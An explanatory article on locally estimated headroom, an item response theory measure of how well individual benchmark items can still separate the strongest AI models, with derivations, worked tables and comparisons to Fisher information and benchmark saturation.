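# Locally estimated headroom: measuring how well a benchmark item can still separate future top models

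## Items, ability and the item characteristic curve

Locally estimated headroom (LEH) is a score that estimates how well a single benchmark question can still separate the strongest AI models from each other. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania, Htut and colleagues, 2021) proposed LEH when many tests of English language understanding no longer separated strong models. The score is based on item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing that give the probability of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and a few properties of the question. IRT fits a curve to each question, and LEH is the slope of that curve at one particular point.

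### The response matrix

An item is one scored question or task. Running several models on the same items produces a response matrix, with one row per model, one column per item, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here is an invented example, small enough to read by eye:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
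| M2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| M3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| M4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| M5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Share correct | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 0% | |

Items 4 and 5 have the same share of correct answers. The two strongest models solve item 4 and the other three miss it. On item 5 the strongest model succeeds, but so does M1, which is tied for last, while M3 and M4 fail. A sixth model's answer to item 4 would therefore help to place it among these five much more than its answer to item 5 would. *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* (Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories. Two examples may each be misclassified by 90% of the classifiers, yet in one case the successful 10% are the most competent ones and in the other they have nothing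 in common.

Averaging along the rows loses information too. M1 and M2 both have two right answers, but on different items. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how one model can get the same score on two benchmarks with quite different mixes of items.

Real matrices are much larger. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items. *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, takes 50 models and 100 items from a public leaderboard and sorts the rows and columns by their totals. The right answers then bunch towards one corner and thin out towards the opposite one, roughly as they do above if item 5 is ignored. Noisy answers, or items that draw on several unrelated skills, would blur this pattern.

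IRT explains the pattern by giving each model a single number, its ability (θ). A person scores lower on a hard test than on an easy one, but their ability is the same on both. *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory* (Hambleton and Jones, 1993) traces this distinction between score and ability to the psychometrician Frederic Lord. θ can't be observed directly, so it is estimated as a model's position on the scale that best accounts for the answers in the matrix. It may not reflect the skill the benchmark is named for. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* gives the example of a coding benchmark with items scraped from a tutorial website. The benchmark's scores could be perfectly stable and still reflect which models had seen that website in training.

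The item characteristic curve plots the probability of a correct answer to one item against ability, θ. This probability is hard to estimate for people because they remember questions they have already seen. Researchers can estimate it for a language model by asking the same question many times, starting afresh each time, and counting the correct answers. However, most response matrices hold only one answer per model and item.

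### Building the curve one parameter at a time

The simplest version has one parameter, difficulty (b):

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here the chance of a correct answer depends only on ability minus difficulty. A model with ability exactly b has a 50% chance. The chance rises to 73% one unit above b and 88% two units above, and falls to 27% and 12% at the same distances below. Changing b shifts the curve left or right without changing its shape, so the curves of all items are parallel. This is the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960. Stanford AIMS Lab proves that if the Rasch model holds, a model's total score contains all the information its answers provide about its ability. M1 and M2 then get the same θ, and a plain average is a perfectly good summary.

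Real items are rarely so uniform. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, cites data on 3,805 people and five multiple-choice tests, with the correlation between success on each item and the score on its test. The correlations varied about five times as much as sampling error could explain. Even without the top and bottom 5% of items they ran from roughly 0.31 to 0.67. Hence a second parameter, discrimination (a):

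P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Discrimination, a, controls how steeply the curve rises around b. If one model is a unit below b and another is a unit above, their chances of answering correctly are 27% and 73% when a = 1, 5% and 95% when a = 3, and 43% and 57% when a = 0.3. As a grows without limit, the curve approaches a step, with certain failure below b and certain success above it. Items 2, 3 and 4 in the invented matrix look like steps. Item 5 would get a much flatter curve, because strong models failed it and a weak one passed it.

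When items differ in discrimination, the plain total no longer captures all the information about ability. Birnbaum showed that a weighted total does, with each right answer counting in proportion to its item's discrimination, a. M1 and M2 have the same plain total, but the weighted total puts M2 ahead because M2 got its second point on item 2, whose results fit the overall order of the models, while M1 got its second point on item 5, whose results do not.

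Neither curve allows for luck. Suppose a test-taker knows the answer with probability F, given by the two-parameter curve, and otherwise guesses, hitting the right answer with probability c. The chance of success is F + (1 − F)c, which rearranges to

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The guessing floor (c) lifts the left end of the curve. With four answer options, one might expect c to be about 0.25. Difficulty is still the ability at which the curve is steepest, but the chance of success there is now (1 + c)/2, or 62.5% in the four-option case. Birnbaum used guessing only to motivate the formula, which can fit well even when guessing doesn't explain the answers. Language models, for example, may be drawn to a particular wrong option, and Land and Bikel note that c can then fall below the rate of blind guessing. Vania and colleagues used this three-parameter curve when they introduced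 LEH.

The fourth parameter is the upper limit (d), the highest chance of success the curve allows even to a very strong model:

P(θ) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Psychometricians added the upper asymptote d to allow for careless slips by able candidates. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and calls it feasibility. In a benchmark, a low d can have causes other than carelessness: the answer key may be wrong, the question may have no single best answer, or the item may be too hard for every model in the data. At θ = b, the chance of a correct answer is now (c + d)/2. Setting d = 1 gives the three-parameter curve, also setting c = 0 gives the two-parameter curve, and also fixing a = 1 gives the Rasch model.

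The next table follows one item with b = 1 as the other parameters come in, keeping each as the next arrives.

| Ability θ | b = 1 only | with a = 2 | with c = 0.25 | with d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 2% | 26% | 26% |
| 0 | 27% | 12% | 34% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 91% | 82% |
| 3 | 88% | 98% | 99% | 89% |

In the last column, a model's probability of answering this item correctly rises by about 25 percentage points as θ goes from 1 to 2, and by about 7 points as θ goes from 2 to 3.

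### What the curve assumes

All of this depends on three assumptions, which Sijtsma and Junker (2006), in *Item Response Theory*, treat as the cornerstones of the field.

One assumption is that a single ability scale is enough. If a benchmark mixes mathematics with coding, and some models are good at one and poor at the other, a single ability value θ per model cannot account for the response matrix.

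Another assumption is local independence, which means that once θ is known, a model's answer to one item gives no further information about its answer to another. The probability of a row of answers is then the product of the probabilities for the separate items, which makes item response models practical to fit. Items that share a reading passage can break this assumption, since a model that misreads the passage is likely to miss several of them.

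The remaining assumption, monotonicity, is that the chance of success never falls as ability rises. The formula satisfies this whenever a is positive and d exceeds c.

Monotonicity seems a reasonable assumption for some benchmarks and a poor one for others, although Zhou and colleagues write that both it and a single scale generally hold for language model benchmarks. Hu and colleagues ranked six models by their accuracy on a benchmark, had each answer every item 20 times, and flagged items where the success rate fell from weaker to stronger models by more than chance would readily explain. Their threshold allows false alarms on up to 5% of well-behaved items. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they flagged between 4% and 8% of items, depending on which six models they used, which is little cause for concern. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, they flagged between 48% and 58%.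 On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, they flagged 4% with one family of models and 28% with a mixed group, so the result depends partly on which models are compared. A flagged item may be faulty, or the order of the models may be wrong for that kind of question.

### An arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit

The probabilities depend on θ and b only through the product a(θ − b). They stay the same if we add 10 to every ability and difficulty, or if we double every ability and difficulty and halve every a. The data therefore cannot determine where zero lies on the ability scale or how long one unit is, so researchers have to choose both. Land and Bikel pull the abilities of their models towards a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which is a common convention.

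θ = 0 means roughly average among the models in the data, not zero ability, and a model at θ = 2 is not twice as able as one at θ = 1. Slopes also depend on the arbitrary unit of θ. If one analyst's unit is half as long as another's, the first analyst's curves have half the slope, although the two agree on every probability. Comparing slopes from separate fits therefore requires putting the fits on the same scale first.

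Birnbaum points out that one may choose any rising curve for a single item and treat that choice as the definition of the ability scale. Once the scale is defined, the shape of every other item's curve is an empirical question, and data can contradict an assumed shape.

### From exam candidates to AI systems

Lord worked out much of this theory for educational tests. In *A Theory of Test Scores and Their Relation to the Trait Measured*, Lord (1951) started from the problem that quirks of the items can distort the scores used to measure people. His curves followed the cumulative normal distribution. In reports from 1957 and 1958, Allan Birnbaum introduced the logistic form, which is mathematically simpler. With a scaling factor of 1.7, the two curves always differ by less than 0.01. Some sources still include that factor in the formula as D, which makes their values of a smaller by a factor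 of 1.7.

Researchers applied item response theory to AI by using models as the respondents. An early trial used only random forests, which differed in their number of decision trees. In 2016, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues extended this to 128 classifiers from 15 families, treating each example in a dataset as an item and each classifier as a respondent. Martínez-Plumed, Prudencio and colleagues developed the approach in a 2019 journal article, *Item response theory in AI*. Fitting the curves requires many respondents to answer most of the items, which models can do even for large datasets. *Dynamic Data Selection for Curriculum Learning via Ability Estimation* (2020) explains that getting people to label every example in such a dataset is impractical.

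When the respondents are models, the population keeps improving, but the shares of correct answers in a matrix describe only the models already tested. In the invented matrix, M5 has solved everything except item 6, so a later model can beat its total only by solving that item. All five models failed item 6. Its curve might rise steeply just above M5's ability, in which case the item could separate the next two strong models, or it might stay flat because the answer key is wrong. The share correct is 0% in both cases, so it can't be used to predict whether the item will separate those models.

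## How locally estimated headroom is calculated

LEH uses an item's fitted curve to estimate how much a slightly better model would gain on it. The calculation has four steps.

1. Fit the curves. From the response matrix, estimate an ability θ for every model and the parameters a, b, c and d for every item. Vania and colleagues fitted one three-parameter model to 29 test sets at once, so d = 1 for all their items.
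2. Find θ*, the highest estimated ability in the data. In their data it belonged to the language model ALBERT-XXL-v2.
3. Differentiate each item's curve with respect to θ, which gives a formula for its slope at any ability.
4. Put θ* into that formula. The result is one number per item, its LEH.

Zhou and colleagues follow the same steps with the four-parameter curve. They expand the acronym as "Local Efficiency Headroom", but cite the 2021 paper for the score and define it as the same derivative.

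### Deriving the formula

It helps to write the four-parameter curve in two parts:

P(θ) = c + (d − c)s, with s = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here s is the plain two-parameter curve, which runs from 0 to 1. Let x = a(θ − b). The derivative of s with respect to x is exp(−x) / (1 + exp(−x))². This equals s(1 − s), because 1 − s = exp(−x) / (1 + exp(−x)). Since x grows by a for each unit of θ, the slope of s against θ is a·s(1 − s). The constant c drops out and the factor (d − c) stays, so at θ = θ*

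LEH = a(d − c)s(1 − s), with s = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ* − b)))

The factor (d − c) is the curve's total rise, and s is the fraction of that rise completed at θ*, the ability of the best current model. We can rewrite s(1 − s) as 1/4 − (s − 1/2)², so it reaches its maximum of 1/4 when s = 1/2, which happens when b = θ*. An item's maximum LEH is therefore a(d − c)/4.

At that maximum, the best model's chance of success is (c + d)/2. So, for a given a, c and d, the item with the most headroom is one that the best model gets right about half the time, not one that it always fails. This differs from the everyday sense of headroom, which is the distance left to a perfect score.

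The same formula in terms of the success rate P at θ* is

LEH = a(P − c)(d − P) / (d − c)

LEH goes to zero as P approaches either the guessing floor c or the upper limit d. With c = 0 and d = 1, it is aP(1 − P), which gives 0.25a for a success rate of 50%, 0.09a for 90% and about 0.01a for 99%.

LEH has no fixed upper bound because a has none. It can't be negative in Vania and colleagues' fit, because they model the logarithm of a, which keeps a positive. If a source's curve includes the scaling factor of 1.7, the slope is also multiplied by 1.7.

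### Five items at θ* = 2

Suppose the best current model has ability θ* = 2, and five items share a = 1.5, c = 0 and d = 1 but differ in difficulty.

| Item | b | Best model's chance of success | LEH |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 98.9% | 0.016 |
| B | 1 | 81.8% | 0.224 |
| C | 2 | 50.0% | 0.375 |
| D | 3 | 18.2% | 0.224 |
| E | 5 | 1.1% | 0.016 |

For item B, the exponent is −1.5 × (2 − 1) = −1.5, so s = 0.818 and LEH = 1.5 × 0.818 × 0.182 = 0.224.

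An LEH of 0.375 at ability 2 means that the chance of success on item C is rising by 37.5 percentage points per unit of ability. A model with ability 2.1 should succeed 53.7% of the time, up from 50% at ability 2. That gain of 3.7 points is close to the LEH estimate of 0.375 × 0.1. The estimate is less accurate over larger steps. At ability 3 the chance is 81.8%, a gain of 31.8 points rather than 37.5, because the curve has begun to flatten.

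If item C had a guessing floor of 0.25, as it might with four answer options, its LEH would fall to 1.5 × 0.75 / 4 = 0.281, because the curve would rise only 75 percentage points over the same range of ability. Adding an upper limit of 0.9 would lower LEH further, to 0.244.

Items A and E have equal scores because LEH depends only on the distance between b and θ*, although a stronger model's ability would be farther from A's difficulty and closer to E's. *GIM* (2026), which describes a benchmark of 820 items, treats the items that every tested model fails as a reserve that adds little to today's leaderboard but could start to separate models later.

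All five scores depend on the estimated ability of a single model. If θ* were 2.5 instead of 2, item B's score would drop to 0.129 and item D's would rise to 0.327. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses three models instead of one to represent the frontier. It fits a two-parameter curve with the guessing floor fixed at 1/k for a question with k options, and at 0 for free responses. It then selects the three highest-ability models from the preceding half-year and counts an item as saturated if all three answered it correctly.

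That rule doesn't use the slope, so it can disagree with LEH. If three models all had ability 2 and answered independently, there would be about a 55% chance (0.818³) that all three got item B right, and the rule would then classify B as saturated despite its LEH of 0.224. But the rule relies less on the fitted curve, which only helps pick the three models.

### Steepness against distance

It is tempting to look for headroom by picking the items with the highest discrimination. This works only for items whose difficulty is close to θ*. Discrimination enters the formula twice, once as a multiplier and once inside the exponential. Far from b, either s or 1 − s is close to 1 and the other is close to exp(−a|θ* − b|), so

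LEH ≈ a(d − c)exp(−a|θ* − b|)

The exponential soon outweighs the multiplier. A steep curve rises almost entirely within a narrow band of ability and is nearly flat outside it. In the next table, D is the distance |θ* − b|, with c = 0 and d = 1.

| Distance D | a = 0.5 | a = 1.5 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.118 | 0.224 | 0.136 |
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.068 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |

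The steepest item has the highest score when its difficulty matches θ*, but the lowest by a wide margin when its difficulty is 2 or 3 away from θ*.

At a distance D from θ*, LEH is highest when the discrimination a satisfies aD ≈ 1.54. This is the solution to aD·tanh(aD/2) = 1, which comes from setting the derivative of a·s(1 − s) with respect to a to zero. LEH at that point is about 0.224(d − c)/D, so an item's greatest possible headroom is inversely proportional to its distance from θ*. Items B and D, with a = 1.5 and D = 1, are very close to this optimum. At D = 3 the best value is a = 0.51, which gives an LEH of about 0.075, some 200 times that of an item with a = 3 at the same distance. However, flat items are not better in general, because an item with a = 0.51 never has an LEH above 0.13 and so separates models only slightly, though over a wide range.

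The same trade-off holds for Fisher information, which combines the slope with the noise in a single answer. *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison* (2021) notes that higher discrimination raises an item's information at its difficulty but makes that information fall faster on either side. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives an example in which the information falls by 88% between two ability levels.

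How much this matters depends on how difficult a benchmark's most discriminating items are. Vania and colleagues found that in most of their datasets these items were either very easy or very hard, where high discrimination is least likely to be useful. In *GIM*, discrimination instead peaks at medium difficulty, and the most informative items lie within three units of zero, although the paper attributes part of this pattern to how the model is fitted. Average discrimination can also mislead for whole benchmarks. In Zhou and colleagues' data, GSM8K ranks second of 11 on mean discrimination but last on mean LEH.

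Psychometricians ran into a related problem in the 1940s, and Jane Loevinger named it the attenuation paradox in 1954. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) recounts Ledyard Tucker's 1946 argument. If all the items on a test are equally difficult and perfectly reliable, anyone who passes one item passes all of them, so the only possible scores are zero and full marks. The test is as reliable as it can be, yet it can only sort people into two groups. *Item Discrimination Indices* applies the name to single items whose discrimination is so high that they are redundant with other items. Step-like curves cause the problem in both cases, although the paradox concerns whole tests and LEH concerns one item at one ability level.

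In *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, Lord (1954) argued that any overall validity coefficient for a group is an average of very different things. His basic concept was a test's discriminating power for a particular decision about a particular examinee. LEH is similar in spirit because it describes an item only at one ability level.

Adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the previous answers, can avoid part of the problem. Cheng and Liou (2002), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing Using the Nearest-Neighbors Criterion*, describe a method by Chang and Ying that asks the least discriminating items first and saves the most discriminating ones until it has a rough estimate of the test-taker's ability. The main purpose was to keep the best items from being overused, and the method estimated ability less accurately than always choosing the most informative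 item. More recently, Chen and Chao (2024), in *Utilizing Real-Time Test Data to Solve Attenuation Paradox in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, proposed another way of selecting items to deal with the paradox.

A fixed benchmark cannot hold back its steep items for a later stage. Weiss (2011), in *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing*, points out that a fixed test made of highly discriminating items of average difficulty is precise for people near that difficulty and much less precise for everyone else. A benchmark item's high LEH can therefore disappear quickly as models improve. An item with a = 3 and b = 2 has an LEH of 0.75 when θ* = 2, but only 0.007 once the best model reaches ability 4. With the same b and a = 0.5, LEH would fall only from 0.125 to 0.098.

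### Which scores can be compared

Within a single fit, LEH scores are directly comparable, because every item's slope uses the same unit of ability and the same θ*. Vania and colleagues fitted all their test sets together, so their LEH scores can be compared across test sets.

The ranking of the items doesn't even depend on the choice of ability scale. Since that scale is partly a convention, as *Some Latent Trait Models* explains, we can replace θ by g(θ), where g is smooth and has a positive slope. Each curve's slope at the best model then becomes

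(old slope) / g′(θ*)

Every item has the same divisor, so the ranking and the ratios between scores stay the same. For example, if we use exp(θ) as the scale, all five scores shrink by a factor of exp(2) ≈ 7.39. Item C's score falls from 0.375 to 0.051 and item B's from 0.224 to 0.030, but C still has about 1.7 times the headroom of B.

Comparisons across different abilities are less robust, because g′ changes along the scale. On the θ scale, item C is steepest at θ = 2. On the exp(θ) scale, it is steepest at the point corresponding to about θ = 0.93, where a model has only a 17% chance of success. The claim that item C separates models best at θ = 2 therefore depends on choosing the logistic scale, although item C separates models better than item A at θ* on every such scale.

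Scores from separate fits are even harder to compare, as the five items show. All of them have a = 1.5, so a Rasch model, which fixes a at 1, fits them equally well. *The Zero-Discrimination Paradox*, a note on the Rasch model, converts between the two fits by multiplying every ability and difficulty by the common discrimination. The best model's ability becomes 3, the difficulties become −1.5, 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 7.5, and every probability stays the same. However, item C's LEH falls from 0.375 to 0.25. An analyst comparing the two numbers would conclude that the item had lost a third of its headroom, even though neither the item nor the models had changed.

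de Ayala (2022), in *Appendices A–G for The Theory and Practice of Item Response Theory*, compares this to reading one thermometer in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. When two fits have items in common, the difficulties of those items can supply the conversion. In de Ayala's version, the ratio of their standard deviations gives the relative size of the units and the means then give the shift. Here the standard deviation of the five difficulties is 2 in the original fit and 3 in the Rasch fit, so the ratio is 1.5. Multiplying the Rasch slopes by 1.5 gives back the original scores.

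Without such a conversion, the error could easily favour one kind of benchmark. Yen reports in *Increasing Item Complexity* that when psychometricians apply the three-parameter model to tests covering a broad range of difficulty, the harder tests frequently show higher average discrimination and a smaller spread of abilities. A hard benchmark fitted on its own might therefore get larger slopes partly because its ability scale has shrunk. Even after a correct conversion, two fits will often have different best models, and some of the difference in LEH then comes from the change in θ*.

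*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* sets out to define a score between 0 and 1 for how well an item discriminates within a band of ability. LEH isn't normalised in this way, so readers can't tell whether a value like 0.05 is high or low without knowing its scale.

### From items to a whole benchmark

A model's expected accuracy on a benchmark is the average of its chances of success on the items. The slope of an average is the average of the slopes, so the mean LEH of a benchmark is the expected gain in accuracy per unit of ability at θ*. For the five items the mean is 0.171, so raising ability from θ* = 2 to 2.1 raises expected accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points, from 50% to 51.7%. If a benchmark weights some items more than others, the mean LEH should be calculated with the same weights.

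Zhou and colleagues rank benchmarks by this mean. Vania and colleagues used the 75th percentile instead, the score that a quarter of the items exceed, as a rough indication of whether a dataset has a substantial number of items that are useful for near-future models. For the five items it is 0.224. The two summaries can differ a great deal, as four invented benchmarks of 100 items show:

| LEH of the items | Mean | 75th percentile |
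|---|---|---|
| All 0.0375 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 |
| 10 at 0.375, 90 at 0 | 0.0375 | 0 |
| 30 at 0.375, 70 at 0 | 0.1125 | 0.375 |
| All 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The mean doesn't distinguish between the first two benchmarks, although the second contains ten excellent items that someone could extract and the first contains none. The 75th percentile gives the second benchmark a score of zero, and it gives the third, in which 70 items are useless, the same score as the fourth. However, a few items with greatly overestimated slopes can't change the 75th percentile much.

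Which is better depends on what the benchmark is for. If people will keep reporting plain accuracy over all the items, the mean is the natural choice because it forecasts how well that accuracy will separate future top models. If they plan to keep only the best items, the upper end of the distribution matters more, and it would be better to look at the whole distribution, which Vania and colleagues also plot for each dataset.

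Neither summary accounts for the number of items. A benchmark of 100 items, twenty like each of A to E, has a mean LEH of 0.171. A model at ability 2.1 should therefore score 1.7 percentage points higher than one at 2.0, but the standard error of that difference is about 4.8 points. With 10,000 items in the same proportions, the mean LEH is still 0.171, but the standard error is about 0.5 points, small enough for the difference to show.

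## Why items on the flat parts of the curve stop separating models

In a flat region of an item's curve, a stronger model has almost the same chance of success as a weaker one. Vania and colleagues call these regions the item's saturation points. Nearly all strong models succeed on an item once they reach its upper flat region, whereas an item with a high LEH is typically one that some near-state-of-the-art models pass and others fail. Enough items would still reveal a tiny difference in the chance of success, and the number needed depends on the noise in the answers as well as on the slope.

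### Signal, noise and Fisher information

Suppose two models near θ* differ in ability by a small amount Δ, and both answer n items with identical curves. Let P be the chance of success at θ*.

1. On each item, the stronger model's chance of success is higher by about LEH × Δ. This is the signal.
2. A right-or-wrong answer with success probability P has variance P(1 − P). If the two models' answers are independent, the difference between them has a variance of about 2P(1 − P).
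3. Averaging over n independent items leaves the expected difference at LEH × Δ but shrinks its standard error to √(2P(1 − P)/n).
4. The signal divided by the standard error is therefore Δ × √(nI/2), where I = LEH² / (P(1 − P)).

I is the item's Fisher information at θ*: the squared slope divided by the variance of the answer. *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison* uses the same definition. The expected difference reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95% threshold, when

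n ≈ 7.7 / (I × Δ²)

Halving the information doubles the number of items, and halving the gap between the models quadruples it.

For the two-parameter curve, LEH is aP(1 − P) and the information is a²P(1 − P), or a × LEH. Items with the same discrimination therefore rank in the same order on both measures, but items with different discriminations may not. An item with a = 0.5 and b = θ* has an LEH of 0.125 and information of 0.06. An item with a = 3 whose difficulty is one unit below θ* has nearly the same LEH, 0.136, but information of 0.41. The best model gets this steeper item right 95% of the time and the other 50% of the time, so its answers to the steeper item are much less noisy.

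Fisher information thus favours steep items more than LEH does. For an item at distance D from θ*, information is highest when aD ≈ 2.40, compared with 1.54 for LEH. As with LEH, though, steepness can't make up for a large distance from θ*. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that higher discrimination had only a modest effect on the information of such items in HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings.

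A guessing floor shifts the peak. With d = 1, the information is

I = a²(P − c)²(1 − P) / ((1 − c)²P)

Setting its derivative with respect to P to zero gives 2P² − P − c = 0, so the best success rate is (1 + √(1 + 8c))/4. The model that has this success rate is at ability

θ = b + (1/a) · ln((1 + √(1 + 8c))/2)

For an item with a = 1.5 and c = 0.25, information peaks 0.21 above b, where the chance of success is 68%, compared with 62.5% at b. LEH still peaks at b. The shift hardly matters in practice, since information is only 3% higher at its peak than at b. The floor matters more, because it reduces information at b by 40% and LEH there by 25%.

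*Application and Simulation of Computerized Adaptive Tests Through the Package catsim* (De Rizzo Meneghetti and Aquino Junior, 2017) reproduces a longer formula by Magis that also includes an upper limit, d. An upper limit below 1 moves the peak back down the ability scale, and when c = 1 − d the two effects cancel and the peak returns to b.

### Does the lower noise make up for the flat curve?

A model that succeeds 98.9% of the time gives very predictable answers, with a variance of 0.011 compared with 0.25 for a model that succeeds half the time. This lower noise might seem to make up for the weaker signal.

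The lower noise on a flat item makes up for only part of its smaller slope. On the two-parameter curve, the slope is proportional to P(1 − P), while the standard deviation of an answer is the square root of P(1 − P). Both go to zero as P approaches 1, but the slope shrinks faster. Take items C and A from the earlier five-item example, with difficulties of 2 and −1. At θ* = 2, the slope of A is 23 times smaller than that of C, and its standard deviation is 4.8 times smaller. The ratio of signal to noise therefore falls by a factor of 4.8, and the number of items needed rises by a factor of about 23. If the noise had stayed the same, the number would have risen by a factor of about 530.

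The noise shrinks enough to help only where the success rate is close to 0 or 1. On a four-option item that a model can only guess at, the success rate is about 25% and the variance about 0.19, so the signal vanishes while most of the noise remains. If items A and E (b = 5) both had a guessing floor of 0.25, their LEH scores would still be equal, at 0.012, but A's information would be 0.018 and E's only 0.0008.

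An upper limit causes the same problem at the top of the curve. If item A had an upper limit of 0.9 and no guessing floor, its LEH would fall only slightly, from 0.016 to 0.015, but its information would fall from 0.024 to 0.002. The best model would fail the item 11% of the time, almost always for reasons unrelated to its ability. LEH barely reflects this loss of information, so the information is also worth calculating when the curves have floors or upper limits.

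### How many items it takes to separate two models

The table compares a model at θ = 2.0 with one at θ = 2.3 on many different items that share the same curve, with a = 1.5, c = 0 and d = 1. The last column gives the number of items at which the expected gap equals 1.96 standard errors.

| b | Success at θ = 2.0 | Success at θ = 2.3 | Gap (percentage points) | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98.9% | 99.3% | 0.40 | 4,400 |
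| 1 | 81.8% | 87.5% | 5.8 | 300 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 11.1 | 150 |
| 3 | 18.2% | 25.9% | 7.7 | 220 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 1.7% | 0.61 | 2,800 |

At b = 2, the variances of the two models' answers are 0.250 and 0.238, which add up to 0.488. The gap is 0.1106, so n = 1.96² × 0.488 / 0.1106² ≈ 153. At b = −1, the variances add up to 0.01785 and the gap is 0.00395, which gives n ≈ 4,390.

The approximation 7.7/(IΔ²) gives 152 for the first case, which is very close, but 3,500 for the second, which is too low. It uses the slope at θ = 2.0, and the easy item's curve is even flatter by θ = 2.3. At b = 5 the curve gets steeper over the same interval, so the hardest item needs fewer copies than the easiest one, even though they have the same LEH at θ = 2.0. With a guessing floor of c = 0.25, the hardest item would need more copies than the easiest, because the number rises from 2,800 to about 70,000 at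 b = 5 but only from 4,400 to 5,900 at b = −1.

These are minimum figures. When the expected gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap will fall short of the threshold about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference takes roughly twice as many copies, about 310 at b = 2 and 9,000 at b = −1.

This assumes local independence, and also that the two models' answers are independent of each other given their abilities. If both models tend to fail the same items for reasons that θ doesn't capture, comparing them item by item cancels some of the noise, so fewer copies are needed. If one model's answers to different items are positively correlated beyond what θ explains, more copies are needed.

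### Test information

Under local independence, a benchmark's information is the sum of its items' information. The standard error of a model's estimated ability is roughly one over the square root of that sum.

The 100-item benchmark has twenty copies of each of the five items. At θ = 2, each copy of C contributes 0.56 to the total information, each copy of B or D contributes 0.34, and each copy of A or E contributes 0.02. The total is 25.7, which gives a standard error of 0.197. Removing all forty copies of A and E would raise the standard error only to 0.201. A benchmark of 100 copies of C would have a standard error of 0.133, compared with 0.64 for 100 copies of A.

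Flat items can also do harm when people compare models by plain accuracy, which weights every item equally. On 150 copies of item C, the models at 2.0 and 2.3 differ by an expected 1.94 standard errors. Adding 150 copies of item A raises this only to 1.97, so the easy items barely help. Adding 150 four-option items that both models can only guess at lowers it to 1.46. Estimating ability with an IRT model largely avoids this problem because it gives very little weight to items on which a model is guessing.

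When P is close to 1, P(1 − P) is close to 1 − P, the chance of an error. If all items have the same discrimination a and no guessing floor, the total test information is therefore about a² times the expected number of errors. If a model makes four errors, its ability estimate depends almost entirely on those four, whether the benchmark has 500 items or 5,000.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) claim that IRT still separates models after the raw score has saturated. They fitted two-parameter curves to six safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a success. As evidence, they point to Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial prompts. On this benchmark, 67 of the 77 models scored above 0.95, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

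A wide range of estimated abilities doesn't by itself show that the items separate models well, because the ability scale stretches out where the curves are flat. Scores of 0.957 and 0.999 correspond to 43 unsafe responses and 1, a difference that is clear without IRT. If every item had a = 1, going from two unsafe responses to one would raise the estimated ability by about 0.7, but the standard errors would be about 0.7 for the first estimate and 1 for the second. Separation depends on the spread relative to the standard error, and flat curves increase both.

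Real benchmarks often provide most of their information at ability levels below those of the strongest models. *How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, a Stanford course project by Katupputhur Ramprasath, plotted test information for six language model benchmarks. In all six it peaked below the average ability of the models tested. For OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the peak was at −1.9, while the average ability was 0.77. In the samples from the knowledge tests MMLU and MedQA, fewer than 5% of the items accounted for over 80% of the information.

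That degree of concentration is probably exaggerated. Katupputhur Ramprasath attributes the narrow peaks to a few items with fitted discriminations above 100. An item with a = 100 has a calculated information of 2,500 at its difficulty, b. This implies that one answer could estimate ability to within 0.02, but a single right-or-wrong answer can show at most which side of b the model's ability is on.

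A benchmark can also be too hard. *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison* fitted curves to 24 test problems for optimisation algorithms. Most of the problems had difficulties between 0 and 5, but the best algorithm had a median ability of only 0.3, and the ability estimates of many algorithms overlapped heavily.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, counted the flat items in the data Zhou and colleagues used, which covered 12 models and 29,309 items from 11 benchmarks. At the top model's ability, 88.0% of the items had Fisher information below 0.0001, compared with 20.9% at the lower quartile of ability. Ten thousand items with information of 0.0001 each would add up to an information of 1, which gives a standard error of one unit of ability.

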